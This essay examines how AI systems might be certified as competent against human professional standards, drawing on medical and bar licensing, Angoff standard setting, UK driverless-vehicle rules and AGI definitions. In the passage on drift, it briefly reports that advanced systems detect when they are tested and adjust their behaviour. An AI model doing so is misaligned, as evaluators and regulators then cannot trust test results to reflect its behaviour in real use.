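# Certifying the Broad Competence of AI Systems Against Human Professional Standards

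## What certifying professional competence means

Certification of professional competence is a formal statement, by someone other than the practitioner, that the practitioner meets a stated standard for a stated range of work. Societies rely on such statements where clients cannot easily judge the work, as in medicine, law and engineering. AI systems now do parts of that work. An evaluator certifying an AI system, like a medical board certifying a young doctor, sees a small sample of the candidate's work and must draw conclusions about the rest.

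A licence is legal permission to do work that the law otherwise reserves for qualified people. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) calls the usual distinction between compulsory licences and voluntary certificates somewhat tenuous, since teachers, for example, often need a certificate to teach. For AI systems, the useful distinction is between an evaluator certifying that a system is competent and a government permitting it to practise, since either can happen without the other.

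### How medicine admits a physician

In the United States, each state's medical board issues its own licences. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards, and its *About Physician Licensure* describes the route they require. It starts with a medical degree, normally four years at an accredited school. Accreditors inspect the school rather than the student, so the degree is mostly evidence that teachers have had years to notice a person who cannot or should not do the work. Many schools think this should be enough, but Margolis and colleagues report the counterargument that schools have reasons to keep weak students, including tuition fees. An examination outside the schools' control should catch graduates whom the schools ought to have failed.

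Holders of the MD degree take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts called Steps. According to USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026), Step 1 assesses the basic sciences, Step 2 assesses the clinical knowledge needed to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 assesses the knowledge needed to treat them unsupervised. Across the three Steps, a candidate answers roughly 1,000 multiple-choice questions and works through 13 or 14 simulated cases on a computer, but never examines a living person.

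Residency, the supervised hospital training after medical school, has to cover what the examination leaves out. Every state requires at least a year of it, and some require two or three. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026), the rules of the council that accredits these programmes, require supervisors to reduce their supervision in stages. New residents begin with a supervisor present or, in some specialties, watching over a live link. Later the supervisor need only be immediately available, and eventually reviews the work afterwards. Programmes must also specify when a resident has to call a senior colleague, and each resident must know the limits of their own authority. Residency should identify doctors who know the right answer but do something else, and those who do not notice when a case is beyond their ability.

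The board then checks the applicant's work history, health and, in many states, criminal record. The licence it issues covers medicine in general. A licence's scope of practice is the tasks, clients and degree of independence it allows. A physician's is formally very wide, since the same licence covers psychiatry and heart surgery. Specialty boards narrow this scope by certifying physicians in particular fields, and hospitals narrow it by granting privileges for specific procedures, which they can suspend, as Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* notes while reporting a proposal to license clinical AI in a similar way. Physicians probably narrow it too, since they mostly decline work they know they cannot do.

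Licences must be renewed every year or two, and renewal usually requires continuing education, which should catch outdated knowledge. Discipline addresses problems that exams and renewal miss. The examples of misconduct in FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* include fraud, sexual misconduct, substance abuse and prescribing without a legitimate reason, hardly any of which would show up in a multiple-choice score. Boards can respond with anything from a reprimand to revocation, and the federation alerts other states within 24 hours when one of their licensees is sanctioned elsewhere. Discipline depends on somebody complaining, and FSMB acknowledges that people under-report.

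So the examination has never carried the decision alone. It sits between schooling that came before it and years of observation that come after.

### From answers to conduct

The examination's own contribution depends on four inferences, identified by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, each of which can fail separately. Cook and Hatala (2016) explain them for medical educators in *Validation of educational assessments*. Suppose a candidate interviews an actor who plays a patient with chest pain. An observer turns the interview into a score. The examiners combine that score with others and treat the total as a measure of ability across the whole field. They then assume that ability under test conditions reflects what the candidate will do with real patients. Finally, they assume that this conclusion justifies a decision to pass or fail the candidate.

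Scoring fails when the record does not match the performance. The observer may have been poorly trained, or the candidate may have cheated. A common remedy is a rubric, a list of criteria graders use to mark the work, but it can omit an important criterion, such as asking about a family history of heart disease.

The next link, generalisation, is a sampling problem. Test makers try to support it with a practice analysis, a study of what members of the profession do, how often, and how much harm their errors cause. From that they can work out a test's coverage, the share of the profession's work that it samples, weighted by frequency or harm. Margolis and colleagues point out that when an examination has only a few long tasks, the choice of tasks can be a large source of error, because some candidates happen to draw more familiar cases than others.

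The evidence is thinnest for extrapolation, the step from ability under test to safe conduct. Care depends on communication, professionalism and teamwork as well as knowledge, and a person who picks the right option on a screen may not do the same thing on a ward at four in the morning. Examiners can narrow the gap with work samples, which are tasks taken from professional work or closely modelled on it. But realism alone doesn't guarantee a better measurement. To test whether a student can interpret heart sounds, Margolis and colleagues suggest that a recording attached to a multiple-choice question may work as well as an elaborate simulated examination.

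The last link is the decision about whether a candidate passes. Examiners usually set the passing score by imagining a minimally competent professional who only just deserves a licence. A sound measurement can still lead to a bad decision. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and to treatment that often doesn't help patients.

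The obvious way to check the whole chain is to compare how well people who pass and people who fail go on to practise. This is impossible for a licence, because those who fail never practise. Specialty certification allows a partial check, because uncertified physicians may still work. Margolis and colleagues cite a finding that board-certified internists are five times less likely to face disciplinary action than uncertified ones. This correlation is encouraging, but certified physicians may differ from the others in many ways besides what the examination measures.

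### Why the chain is weaker for AI

Cook and Hatala write that, strictly speaking, validity evidence applies only to the purpose, context and group of learners in which researchers collected it. Everything known about what a licensing score predicts comes from human graduates. Applying it to AI systems assumes measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing, on the same scale, in two populations. Without that assumption, how well the test measures the ability it is meant to measure (its construct validity) is an open question for AI systems, even if it is well established for people.

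The assumption is doubtful because examiners take for granted much that they never test. They have little reason to ask whether a candidate understands that an unconscious patient cannot swallow a tablet. Candidates know this from common sense and from their training, since only students and graduates of recognised medical schools may sit the USMLE. Examiners also rely on the fact that skills often occur together. Someone who can manage a diabetic emergency can almost certainly take a blood pressure, so the exam need not test the latter.

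A standard formula from psychometrics gives a feel for how much work this last assumption does. Suppose success on any one case correlates with success on any other at *r*. The reliability of a total over *k* cases is then

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where reliability means the share of the variation in totals that reflects real differences in ability rather than luck in the draw of cases. Take 14 cases, about as many as Step 3 has. If *r* is 0.3, reliability is 0.86. If *r* is 0.05, it falls to 0.42, and more than half the variation is luck. The correlations here are invented, but the point holds generally: a short test of a broad field works only if its parts predict one another.

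In AI systems, one ability is often a poor predictor of another. Researchers speak of "jagged" intelligence or competence. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), which traces the label to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, uses it for strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs and reproduces the pattern in small neural networks. On naturally occurring inputs, the networks' predictions were almost perfect, with an average error less than a thirtieth of the paper's threshold for success. On some specially constructed inputs, the same networks put about a quarter of their probability on the wrong outcomes. The paper's explanation is that a network learns an intermediate skill only as far as its main task rewards it, so its mistakes collect near certain boundaries. These are toy systems, and in a large model researchers rarely know which intermediate skills a task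 needs. Still, the result shows that an excellent average can coexist with large local errors, which is one reason for adversarial search, the deliberate hunt for inputs on which a system fails.

People are uneven too, but their weak spots are fairly easy to guess. Nobody is surprised when a dermatologist is rusty on heart failure. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this predictability as central, arguing that a system's value depends on both its average quality and whether users can tell where it is reliable. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes much of the problem to missing common sense and weak metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The paper concedes that developers may well patch any given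 example, but it focuses more on the type of failure than the number. A system that does not recognise the limits of its ability fails a requirement that residency rules set for first-year doctors.

AI weakens even the scoring link. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that institutions have long relied on a correlation between competent-looking output and actual competence, and that AI breaks it by reducing the effort of producing plausible work faster than the effort of checking it. This is an opinion piece without measurements, but the worry is practical for anyone who grades polished prose against a rubric.

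An AI system can also be copied, so a single blind spot can affect far more patients than one physician's would. If one physician in a hundred misreads a certain rash, roughly one patient in a hundred with that rash is affected, and a second opinion will usually correct the error. If a single AI system with the same blind spot sees all those patients, it will misread the rash in nearly all of them, and another copy is likely to repeat the error. Copies can answer differently, since many systems choose their words partly at random, but they share the same underlying tendency. Copying also helps the evaluator. Testing one copy tests every identical copy, and the evaluator can repeat a case a thousand times without harming anyone, which no medical board can do with a graduate.

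The benefit lasts only as long as the system stays the same. Physicians change slowly enough for renewal every year or two to make sense, but a developer can replace a model, its instructions or its tools overnight. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, add that performance can drift even without a replacement, as inputs and patterns of use change. They also warn that advanced systems increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, which undermines inferences from test results to behaviour in use.

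### What a certificate of competence covers

Organisations can already obtain several certificates related to AI, and buyers could easily mistake them for evidence of competence. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and SOC 2 covers how securely a service company handles customer data. A hospital supplier could hold both and still sell a model that misreads electrocardiograms, because neither audit involves checking the model's readings against a cardiologist's. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten governance instruments and found that they covered process and risk management well, but that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves.

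The remedy they propose is a certificate of trustworthiness, which would cover safety, fairness and benefit in real use. Competence is narrower. It means that the system does a stated range of work at least as well as a minimally competent professional. The two overlap in places, since keeping a client's secrets is part of a lawyer's job. But a competent system can still be unfair in who gets to use it, and careful governance doesn't ensure that a system is good at the work.

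A certificate for one occupation also differs from a claim of competence across many. For one occupation, the evaluator can list the tasks, sample them and report how much of the list the sample covers. Margolis and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 1,100 licensed occupations in the United States, and no board issues a licence for professional work in general. Success in medicine and law would be good evidence of competence in accountancy only if the system's skills were correlated across occupations, as people's tend to be, and that is in doubt. Without strong evidence of such a correlation, a claim about twenty occupations needs a separate chain of inference for each. An average over many occupations could also hide one in which the system is dangerous. Lovén favours narrower credentials for specific workflows, much as aviation separates a pilot's certificate from the rating for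 a type of aircraft.

### False passes and false fails

A false pass certifies a candidate below the standard, and a false fail refuses one who meets it. A missed failure, by contrast, is a particular failure that the system would show in use but that testing did not reveal. A system can have some missed failures and still deserve its pass, just as every competent physician makes some mistakes that no examiner foresaw.

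Imprecise scores cause errors of both kinds. If a candidate's true ability is 1.5 points below the passing score, and the test's random error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the candidate will pass 31% of the time. Margolis and colleagues note that the people running a testing programme know they have misjudged some candidates near the passing score but cannot tell which ones.

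A false pass harms patients and clients first, then employers and the profession's reputation. A false fail harms the candidate, who may have trained for a decade, and the public, which loses a competent practitioner. When an AI system is wrongly failed, its developer suffers less than a human candidate would, since it can revise the product and reapply. The people who would have used the system may suffer more, particularly those who have no professional to turn to. Both errors do more harm with an AI system because one decision covers every copy.

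An evaluator can make the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that the system is below the standard. Certifying does less expected harm than refusing when *p* times the harm of a false pass is smaller than (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false fail. If a false pass is nine times as harmful, *p* has to be under 10%. It is hard to agree on that ratio, and evaluators may give false passes too much weight, because a false pass can end in a public scandal, while nobody sees the good that an undeployed system would have done.

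Repeated attempts make false passes more likely. If each attempt were independent, the candidate with a 31% chance of passing each time would have a 77% chance of passing at least once in four attempts, the most the USMLE allows. A developer can produce a slightly altered version of its system every week, so treating each version as a new candidate effectively removes the limit.

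## Choosing the human standard and the passing score

An evaluator can identify a false pass only after someone has chosen the standard, and "as good as a human professional" leaves most of that choice open. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that "better than the average human" leaves unstated which humans, which tasks, and how much access and effort each side gets. A radiologist with ten minutes, the patient's earlier scans and a colleague to consult is much harder to match than the same radiologist with one image and thirty seconds.

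### Which human?

Licensing boards use the minimally competent professional as their standard. Most practitioners are probably well above that level, and boards can accept it in newcomers partly because people improve with experience. An AI system that barely passes may stay at that level until its developer changes it.

The average practitioner is a higher standard, and an odd one for a licence, because half the profession would have to stop work if boards held people to the median. The mean can also mislead when a few people do very badly. Suppose nine physicians each make a serious error in 2% of cases and a tenth does so in 12%, so that their mean error rate is 3%. A system with an error rate of 2.5% would do better than the mean but worse than nine of the ten physicians.

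An expert standard makes sense for a system that gives second opinions to specialists, but in routine work it would exclude systems that are better than most of the people now doing that work.

Courts apply a different kind of standard in negligence cases, asking whether a reasonably prudent practitioner would have acted as the defendant did in the same circumstances. They judge conduct rather than outcome, so a surgeon whose patient dies may have done nothing wrong. An evaluator could apply the same idea by having practitioners review a system's errors and mark those that no prudent colleague would have made. The model bill described in the discussion of licences uses a prudent-provider test.

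The remaining option is to compare the system with whoever would otherwise do the work. That could be a specialist, an exhausted junior doctor or nobody, depending on the place and time. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers fill most jobs with specialists rather than randomly selected people, so this standard is often demanding. The research group Epoch AI also uses an employee as its standard (discussed under work samples).

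The choice of human standard and passing score can determine whether an AI system passes. Suppose a system advises patients on whether to go to hospital and makes a serious error in 4% of cases. The figures in this example are invented.

| Standard | Serious errors by the humans | Result for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1% | Fails |
| Average practitioner | 3% | Fails |
| Minimally competent professional | 5% | Passes |
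| Person who would do the work (an overstretched junior at night) | 7% | Passes |
| Reasonably prudent practitioner | No fixed rate | Depends on the errors |

For the last row, the evaluator has to look at the individual errors. If they all occur in ambiguous cases on which good physicians disagree, the system may pass. If one error in ten is telling someone with crushing chest pain to rest at home, the system should probably fail, even though that happens in only 0.4% of cases.

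A developer who can choose the standard after seeing the results will usually find one that the system passes, so somebody else should set it before testing starts. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a strict division of labour. A public authority makes the value judgement, setting the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to, and engineers then test whether the system meets that limit. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. Such a target avoids the argument over which humans to compare the system with, but someone still has to justify the number, and in medicine or law it is hard to see how to do that without asking how often people fail.

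### The Angoff method

Once a licensing body has chosen the minimally competent professional, it has to turn that imagined person into a score on a particular test. Many bodies use a method named after William Angoff, an American psychometrician who described it in 1971. The details vary, but it usually goes like this:

1. The licensing body recruits a panel of judges who know the profession, ideally including people who supervise beginners.
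2. The judges agree on a description of the minimally competent candidate, including what such a person still gets wrong.
3. Working alone, each judge estimates, for each question, the chance that this candidate would answer correctly. It can help to picture 100 such candidates and guess how many would get the question right.
4. The organisers average the judges' estimates for each question, and then average those figures across the whole test. The result is the proposed passing score.
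5. Many panels then discuss their disagreements, look at how real candidates performed, and revise their estimates before the licensing body adopts a score.

Take a test with four questions. Three judges put the chance of a correct answer to question 1 at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, which gives an average of 0.90. The averages for the other three questions are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60. The passing score is

(0.90 + 0.70 + 0.50 + 0.60) / 4 = 2.70 / 4 = 0.675

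or 67.5%. Nobody can get 2.7 questions right, so in practice a candidate needs three. On a 200-question exam with the same averages, the candidate would need 135.

The passing score is the average score a borderline candidate would get. On a long exam, about half of borderline candidates will therefore pass, depending on luck. A body that worries more about false passes can set the score somewhat higher. The passing score applies only to one set of questions, since harder questions would produce lower estimates and so a lower passing score. A report that a system "scored 70%" therefore means little without the passing score for that test.

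### Why the judges may misjudge an AI system

The judges can picture a borderline human because they have taught and supervised such people, but they have no similar experience with borderline AI systems. A question that is easy for a human beginner may also be hard for an AI system.

*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) gives some idea of how much the difficulty of test items can differ between people and language models. The study estimated the difficulty of items about everyday digital skills from people's responses and, separately, from responses generated by language models. Relative to the other items, scanning a PC for malware was 1.77 logits (units of log-odds) harder in the models' responses than in people's, and installing apps on a mobile device was 0.86 logits easier. On a simple right-or-wrong question, the first gap would lower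 a 50% chance of success to about 15%, and the second would raise it to about 70%. Several other gaps were close to zero, and these items are very different from those on a licensing exam. Still, a judge picturing a person would have no reason to expect the large gaps.

A more serious problem is that the same answer can imply different things about what a person and a system know beyond the exam. Suppose a system misses question 1 in the example above, which the judges rated easiest, and gets the others right. It scores 75% and passes. If the answers are independent, a borderline human would produce that pattern only about 2% of the time (0.10 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.60), and an examiner who noticed it would probably assume a careless mistake. In a system, the same miss could come from a gap in the basic knowledge that examiners take for granted and seldom test. Similarly, a correct answer to a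 hard question suggests years of study in a person, but a system's training data may have included a nearly identical question.

The passing score still describes the borderline human correctly, but it is doubtful that a system with the same score has the same abilities. This is the problem of measurement invariance again. Asking the judges to picture an AI system instead would not help much, because they would be guessing about a candidate that could change next month and fitting the standard to that candidate rather than to what patients need. A better option is to keep the human passing score and add conditions, such as a minimum score in every area of practice and automatic failure for any mistake on a list of dangerous ones.

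### The careful and competent driver

Lawmakers regulating self-driving vehicles have had to turn a human standard into a test for machines. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which ministers must consider when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The government must write these principles with the aim of making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. As *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes, "careful and competent" was already the legal benchmark for human drivers. That benchmark closely resembles the prudent practitioner of negligence law.

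The standard is higher than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The government's consultation on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes how the standard was chosen. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England, Wales and Scotland, considered three options: a careful and competent driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed beyond that, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent driver, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

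Respondents to a later call for evidence could not agree on a definition of such a driver. The government could have avoided this disagreement by setting a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or performance equal to the safest few per cent of them. It left such targets out of its draft for practical reasons. Proving that a vehicle meets one takes a great deal of driving, and Britain has no large self-driving fleet. Risk varies between types of road, and local collision records are not always reliable. Crash statistics also become available too late for a minister who must decide before the vehicles are on the road.

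The government turned to behaviour instead, because that was how most people described good driving when asked. It grouped their answers into five themes: vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to conditions. It then drafted ten principles from these themes and some concerns specific to automated vehicles. A vehicle should, for example, respond to hazards proactively, behave in ways that others can predict, and drive itself only within the limits of its design. Examiners can set up situations to test these behaviours in simulation, on a track or on the road. Two British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use for human learners. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver more concretely, as someone good enough to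 enter the training programme for driving examiners. This would tie the standard to real people whose driving the authority can observe.

The draft also limits which human drivers a developer may use for comparison. The data should come from similar places and circumstances, and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so a developer cannot claim success by beating a population that includes drunk drivers.

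Two weaknesses remain. The principles contain phrases such as "contextually appropriate action", which examiners could interpret very differently. The government also assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. The same inference from test to practice is hard to support for physicians, and a vehicle could behave correctly throughout testing but still crash in ways a person never would. The Act requires the government to monitor the fleet's safety and report every year. Driverless crash data, which a later section examines, offer the most direct check on the assumption. The principles were still a draft when the consultation opened in June 2026, and CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives 9 September as the closing date.

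International rules follow a similar pattern. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as the first international one. UN News (2026) reports that the systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The draft text presented this comparison as a "general concept", so most of the practical demands come from other requirements. Manufacturers must have their safety management audited, show that their test environments are credible, record safety data and keep monitoring vehicles in use. They must also present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A companion proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls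 for combining virtual, track and real-world testing. The regulation will not apply everywhere because, according to a legal notice from the United Nations (2026), countries can opt out by giving notice that they disagree with it or do not intend to apply it.

A profession could copy this approach by asking what careful and competent practitioners visibly do. For instance, a careful physician asks about allergies before prescribing and refers patients whose cases they aren't qualified to handle. Evaluators can test for both behaviors without first measuring how many patients the average physician harms.

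### Standards for many occupations at once

Some proposed standards cover nearly all intellectual work. A system that meets one is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), but definitions of AGI differ widely.

"Levels of AGI", a framework that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out in *Position* (2023), rates AI systems by human percentiles. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" (formerly "Virtuoso") the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Below these is "Emerging", for systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. The comparison group includes only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent.

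For an evaluator, this standard is both too strict and too loose. Matching the median physician at medicine is harder than matching one who only just deserves a licence. But because the requirement covers only *most* tasks, a "Competent" system could reach the median in hundreds of tasks and still be hopeless at medicine. Morris and colleagues decline to specify the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. They also suggest that once a system passes most of a broad and growing test, its remaining failures will eventually be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. That assumption may be reasonable for a general label, but it is risky for a licence, because jagged systems can fail on cases that look ordinary to a professional, and a failure that is rare across all human tasks may be common in one clinic.

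*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares systems with a "well-educated adult" instead. It uses a standard psychological theory of human cognition to divide intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and the ability to store new long-term memories. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing long-term memories. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, so the scores are more useful for illustrating the method than for judging current systems.

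The total has the same weakness as an Angoff score, since strength in one area can hide failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store any new memories, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also say they measure cognitive abilities rather than specialised, economically valuable know-how. A score of 100% would therefore not show that a system could practise law, just as being well educated doesn't qualify a person to practise it.

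Aguilera Briones applied competing definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric approach and under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so another assessor might disagree on particular cases, but the verdict depends heavily on the definition. Public claims often omit the definition. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of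 AGI* (2026) found that neither had named a definition, test or threshold. By contrast, the researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed ten specific tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a contract provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition too vague to settle a contractual dispute. According to press reports, the companies' 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. That test measures commercial success, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without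 being intelligent.

OpenAI and Microsoft changed the process for declaring AGI in October 2025. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. OpenAI announced that its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel did so. The panel would have been something like a licensing board for general competence, except that large payments between the two companies would have depended on its verdict. In February 2026, the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged.

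The provision no longer appears to be in force. Under an amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, and notes that The Verge agrees. The announcement only summarises the contract, so the panel could conceivably keep a minor role, but neither the payments nor the licence now seems to depend on its verdict.

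### Should AI match humans, exceed them or fall short of them?

The British government favors matching careful drivers largely because a higher standard would require more of manufacturers than international rules already do, and so delay the safety benefits. Industry respondents added that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. But "half as many serious errors" would be an adequate definition, and although it would be hard to measure, so is equivalence. Supporters of a higher standard replied that matching people was unambitious given what the vehicles can do. The consultation also cites survey research suggesting that a higher standard could significantly increase public support.

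Scale alone doesn't establish that AI should exceed humans, even though its errors repeat across every copy. If physicians and a system both err in 2% of cases, a million cases produce 20,000 errors either way. But repeated errors make second opinions less useful, as with the misread rash. If two physicians err independently, both will be wrong in 0.04% of cases (0.02 × 0.02). If two copies of a system make all the same errors, both will be wrong in 2% of cases, fifty times as many. The real gap is smaller because physicians also tend to err on the same hard cases.

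Repetition also makes errors easier to find and correct. A flaw that affects thousands of people leaves a pattern in the data, and a developer can fix every copy at once, while each physician has to unlearn a bad habit separately. So the case for a stricter standard is strongest where errors are irreversible or slow to be noticed, and where the only second opinion comes from another copy of the same system. Requiring the system only to match human professionals is easier to defend where one of them independently checks its output.

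The main reason to accept less than human competence is that some people have no access to a professional. Suppose that an infection seriously harms 10% of untreated patients, 4% of those treated by an AI system and 2% of those treated by a minimally competent physician. In a district with no physician, the realistic alternative to the system is no treatment, so refusing to certify it would seriously harm 60 more of every thousand infected patients. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car should be compared with a person using modern driver assistance, because that is the realistic alternative.

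Critics of this argument can reply that certification may change the alternative. A government that has a cheap system may stop trying to recruit a physician, which could leave poorer patients permanently with worse care. Suppose, using the same invented figures, that certifying the system ends any chance of getting a physician. The system still reduces expected harm unless that chance was above 75%. This is a strong argument for certification in places that have waited decades for a doctor, but a much weaker one where a clinic has a temporary vacancy.

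The British rules for vehicles do not allow this exception. Because the Act sets both aims, a vehicle that is worse than a careful driver but better than the drunk drivers it replaces fails the standard, even though it would save lives. That is easier to accept on the road, where most passengers have other ways to travel, than in medicine, where some patients have no other care. If an evaluator accepts a lower standard, the certificate must cover only the places that justify that standard. The system that prevents 60 harms per thousand in the district would cause 20 more harms per thousand in a city where patients could have seen the physician.

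## Mapping the work and measuring what a test leaves out

A standard such as "as good as a careful and competent physician" applies to all of a physician's work, but a test can include only some of it. A licensing body finds out what the work consists of before writing questions. An evaluator of AI systems needs to do the same to choose test tasks and judge how much the parts left out could matter.

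### How a licensing body maps a profession

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes bar examination materials for most American states, carried out a practice analysis in 2019, described in its *Phase 2 Report of the Testing Task Force*. NCBE first listed what newly licensed lawyers do and need to know, using earlier studies, job advertisements and a federal database of occupations. Lawyers in three focus groups corrected the lists, and 82 people tried out a survey based on them. The final survey covered 179 tasks, 77 areas of knowledge, 36 skills and traits, and 24 kinds of software.

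NCBE asked lawyers licensed for three years or less about their own work, and asked more senior lawyers about the newcomers they had worked with. Respondents rated how often newcomers do each task, from 0 (not applicable) through 1 (yearly) to 4 (weekly), and how critical it is, from 0 to 3. The full list was too long for one person, so NCBE randomly assigned each respondent one of four portions. The 14,846 lawyers who supplied ratings weren't a random sample, because the United States has no central register of lawyers, but they broadly resembled the profession. The newcomers' ratings agreed closely with the senior lawyers' ratings.

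The most common tasks included identifying the issues in a client's case and researching case law. Drafting constitutional amendments was among the rarest. Examiners turn such ratings into a blueprint, which sets how much of the exam each topic gets and gives more weight to tasks that are widespread, frequent and critical. A common rule of thumb is to consider a task only if at least half of new practitioners do it. Applied strictly, that rule would probably exclude maintaining a trust account for clients' money, which few new lawyers do but where mistakes can seriously harm clients. NCBE treated the rule as a guideline. According to NCBE's *Final Report of the Testing Task Force*, two committees of practitioners, legal educators and bar admission representatives then applied their own judgement to the data.

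The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) has more explicit rules about harm. Its blueprint covers the assessments that internists (specialists in adult medicine) take to stay certified. ABIM (2026) explains that more than 300 internists rated the frequency and importance of each topic as low, medium or high. They judged importance by factors such as the risk of a serious adverse outcome and whether physicians often make mistakes. ABIM compared the ratings with national data on patient visits and hospital discharges, then set a target share of questions for each branch of medicine, such as 15% for cardiovascular disease, 10% for infectious disease and 1% for ophthalmology.

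At least 75% of questions must address high-importance content, no more than 25% may address medium-importance content, and none may address low-importance content. Separately, at most 18% may concern rare topics. An exam with 170 scored questions can therefore include about 30 on rare topics, such as necrotising soft-tissue infections, which internists seldom see but rated as highly important.

Quotas like these avoid the easy mistake of multiplying frequency and criticality ratings as if they were measured amounts. On NCBE's scale, a weekly task gets a 4 and a yearly task a 1, though the weekly task comes up 52 times as often, and a criticality of 3 need not mean three times the harm of a 1. Multiplying the ratings would give a weekly task of low criticality more weight (4) than a yearly task of high criticality (3), even if an error in the yearly task could ruin the client.

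A good blueprint doesn't have to match frequency exactly. ABIM (2017) describes a study that compared exam questions from 2010 to 2013 with more than 120,000 patient contacts. For 69% of the questions, the condition's share of the exam was in line with how often internists saw it. Internists considered most of the over-represented conditions, such as vasculitis (inflammation of the blood vessels), extremely important despite their rarity.

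### Mapping work for AI systems

AI evaluators seldom survey a profession themselves. Most start from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, which NCBE also used as a source. O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file gives the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations. An evaluator can use the database as a sampling frame, a list from which to draw test tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) used it this way to identify 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations, and measured coverage as the share of employment its test tasks represented.

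Evaluators usually exclude a lot of work before they sample. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) used O\*NET to choose the fields for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long computer-based tasks. They kept only work that people can do at a computer and whose results a grader can check objectively. Screening and merging reduced 1,016 entries to 117 occupational codes. They grouped these into 51 fields and added four more for emerging work that the official classification lacks.

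The coverage figure depends heavily on the choice of map. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional work samples and reports the coverage of its 220 public tasks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, and Sun and colleagues calculated the coverage of the same tasks using their own maps.

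| Unit of work | Share covered by GDPval | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Specific O\*NET tasks | 14% (208 of 1,470) | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Fields in Agents' Last Exam | 29% (16 of 55) | Sun and colleagues |
| Broad domains of work | 48% | Wang and colleagues |
| General work activities | 59% | Wang and colleagues |
| General work activities | 63% (26 of 41) | Patwardhan and colleagues |

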